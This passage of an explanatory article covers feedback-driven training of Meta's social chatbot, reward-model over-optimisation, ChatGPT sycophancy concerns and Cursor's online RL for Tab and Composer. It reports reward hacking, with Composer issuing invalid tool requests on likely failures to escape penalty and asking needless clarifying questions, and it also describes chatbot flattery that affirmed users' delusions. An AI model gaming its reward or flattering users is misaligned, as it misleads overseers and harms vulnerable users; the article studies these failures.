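In each cycle, the team collected conversations with the latest version, had annotators judge responses, and updated the reward models. They then trained a new model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. They used DPO to make small fixes for urgent safety and style problems. Training began from Llama 3.1 70B, apparently in every cycle, similar to the restarts that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. During reinforcement learning, the reference model was a moving average of the starting model and later checkpoints, so it followed the policy only gradually.

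Meta measured two kinds of engagement in week-long A/B tests. *Breadth* is the average share of days on which users engaged with the characters. *Depth* is the average amount of activity among users who engaged at all, so it can rise simply because the least active users leave. The table gives the change in each, and the *win rate*, which is how often a reward model preferred the new version's response to the old version's. Asterisks mark changes that were statistically significant:

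| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

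Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases, all but version 12, as positive on both measures, although version 8's breadth was slightly negative, with a difference within the margin of error. Some of the gains did not come from tuning. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, as much as the version's whole gain. The increase in version 10 came mainly from letting the model decide to send images without being asked.

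Two other A/B tests isolated training choices. In one, the team trained the same starting model once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The newer prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Fresh prompts matter because each one includes the earlier part of a conversation, with replies from whichever model was deployed at the time. In the other test, GRPO produced 1.52% more breadth than online DPO. The researchers think this is because GRPO learns from the scores of all the sampled responses, but they say other design choices can matter more than the loss.

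Conversation history can also preserve unwanted habits. When the team removed emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the policy copied the style of earlier turns. The reward model may also have given higher scores to a warm tone, which tends to come with emojis, and removing the emojis before scoring wouldn't prevent that.

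The social chatbot was worse than Llama 3 70B at some other tasks. Version 7 scored 50.5% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 68.0% for Llama, and 66.6% on the coding test MBPP, compared with 86.0%. The gap was smaller on MMLU, a general knowledge test, where version 7 scored 79.5% and Llama scored 83.6%. After more rounds of tuning, version 14 scored higher than version 7 on MATH (58.7%) and MMLU (84.5%), but lower on MBPP (55.8%).

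### Why version 12 failed

The reward model scored version 12 above the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, the highest win rate of any release. On prompts from internal testing, the win rate was only 43.7%, so by that measure the new version was worse. Engagement depth among users fell by 2.9%, consistent with the internal result. Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation. The low internal win rate was a sign that the improvement on user prompts didn't generalise.

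Afterwards, they set a ceiling of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. They write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits and that engagement recovered. But according to their own results, version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest breadth gain of any version. Version 11 had also done well at 66.5%, so the ceiling would have blocked two of the most successful releases.

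The gap between the two win rates identifies the failure better. It was 27 percentage points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other release after launch. The team now treats a large gap as a warning too. Only one release has failed, so neither rule has been tested much. The right ceiling would also depend on how accurate the reward model is.

### Whether engagement is a good target

Nie and colleagues argue that social conversation has no right answers to check against, so developers need some measure of whether people find it worthwhile. Their product is meant for entertainment and social connection, and people are free to stop using it. While the model was being tuned for engagement, it also got better at following instructions. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8, partly because annotators corrected such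 responses. Han and colleagues claim only that hearts are a practical proxy for satisfaction, not a direct measure of it.

The main objection is that people can use something more without being better off. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, argues that tuning for short-term approval can work against users' long-term interests. It describes conversations in which frightened or uncertain users developed delusions while a chatbot kept affirming their interpretation. Users in such a conversation may approve of every supportive reply. Neither of Meta's studies measured whether users were better off. The correlation between hearts and continued use doesn't answer the objection, because continued use is also a form of engagement.

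OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to measure users' well-being. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. Either way, an update that encouraged these people to spend more time with ChatGPT would count as a success in an engagement test.

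The pressure to increase engagement continued after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and that some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing The Wall Street Journal, later reported that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals".

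### Frequent updates at Cursor

User signals are easier to trust when users can judge the result. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer either accepts it or doesn't. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by company researchers Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how they train the model on these decisions with a policy gradient. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so this signal is far more plentiful than hearts. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

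In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The best policy therefore makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The Love reward gave the chatbot no comparable incentive to withhold suggestions.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. For example, if they had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and reject 54 instead of 75.

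Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests check for major regressions. In A/B tests, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

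Composer still found ways to exploit the reward. The developers had been discarding training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. The developers fixed this by counting these examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced how often it edited code, but the developers noticed the trend and changed the reward.

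Meta found the opposite bias in a thumbs-up classifier, which discouraged clarifying questions. Neither reward accounted for whether a question was needed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide when real users are trying to get work done, provided that the reward captures what they want. That condition is easier to meet in programming, where users can run the code to see whether it works, however much the model praises them, and often respond within an hour. A user asking for personal advice may enjoy the praise and not learn for months whether the advice was good.

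### What developers could detect before release

Whether a test caught a problem depended largely on whether it measured something other than what the developers had tuned for:

| Case | Result that looked good | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users' reactions in the A/B test | Expert testers' doubts |
| Love-tuned model | Love reactions in the A/B test | Helpfulness scores and unnecessary farewells |
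| Version 12 | Win rate on user traffic | Win rate on internal traffic, then engagement in the A/B test |
| Composer's clarifying questions | The reward itself | Falling rate of edits |

The A/B test revealed the problem with version 12 because the policy had learned to score well on a reward model, while the test measured what users did. GPT-4o's reward included users' approval, and its A/B test also measured approval, so flattery improved both. A larger or longer test of the same kind might only have made OpenAI more confident. The Love-tuned model received more hearts in its test, and the researchers found its problems by checking helpfulness separately and reading the conversations.

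Frequent releases leave less time for such checks. With a release every five hours, a week-long A/B test like Meta's would span more than 30 versions. Developers who release this frequently must rely on automated tests before each release and monitoring afterwards, so some users will run into problems before anyone fixes them.

A/B tests are also poor at detecting rare harms, even when developers measure those harms. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 10,000 people, that would be about seven. If an update doubled the number to 14, the difference could easily be due to chance.

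Developers can look for such harms more directly by writing prompts like those from users in distress or with false beliefs and checking how the model responds. They don't have to wait for rare cases to appear, but they must think of each problem in advance. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, but its testers still noticed that something was wrong.
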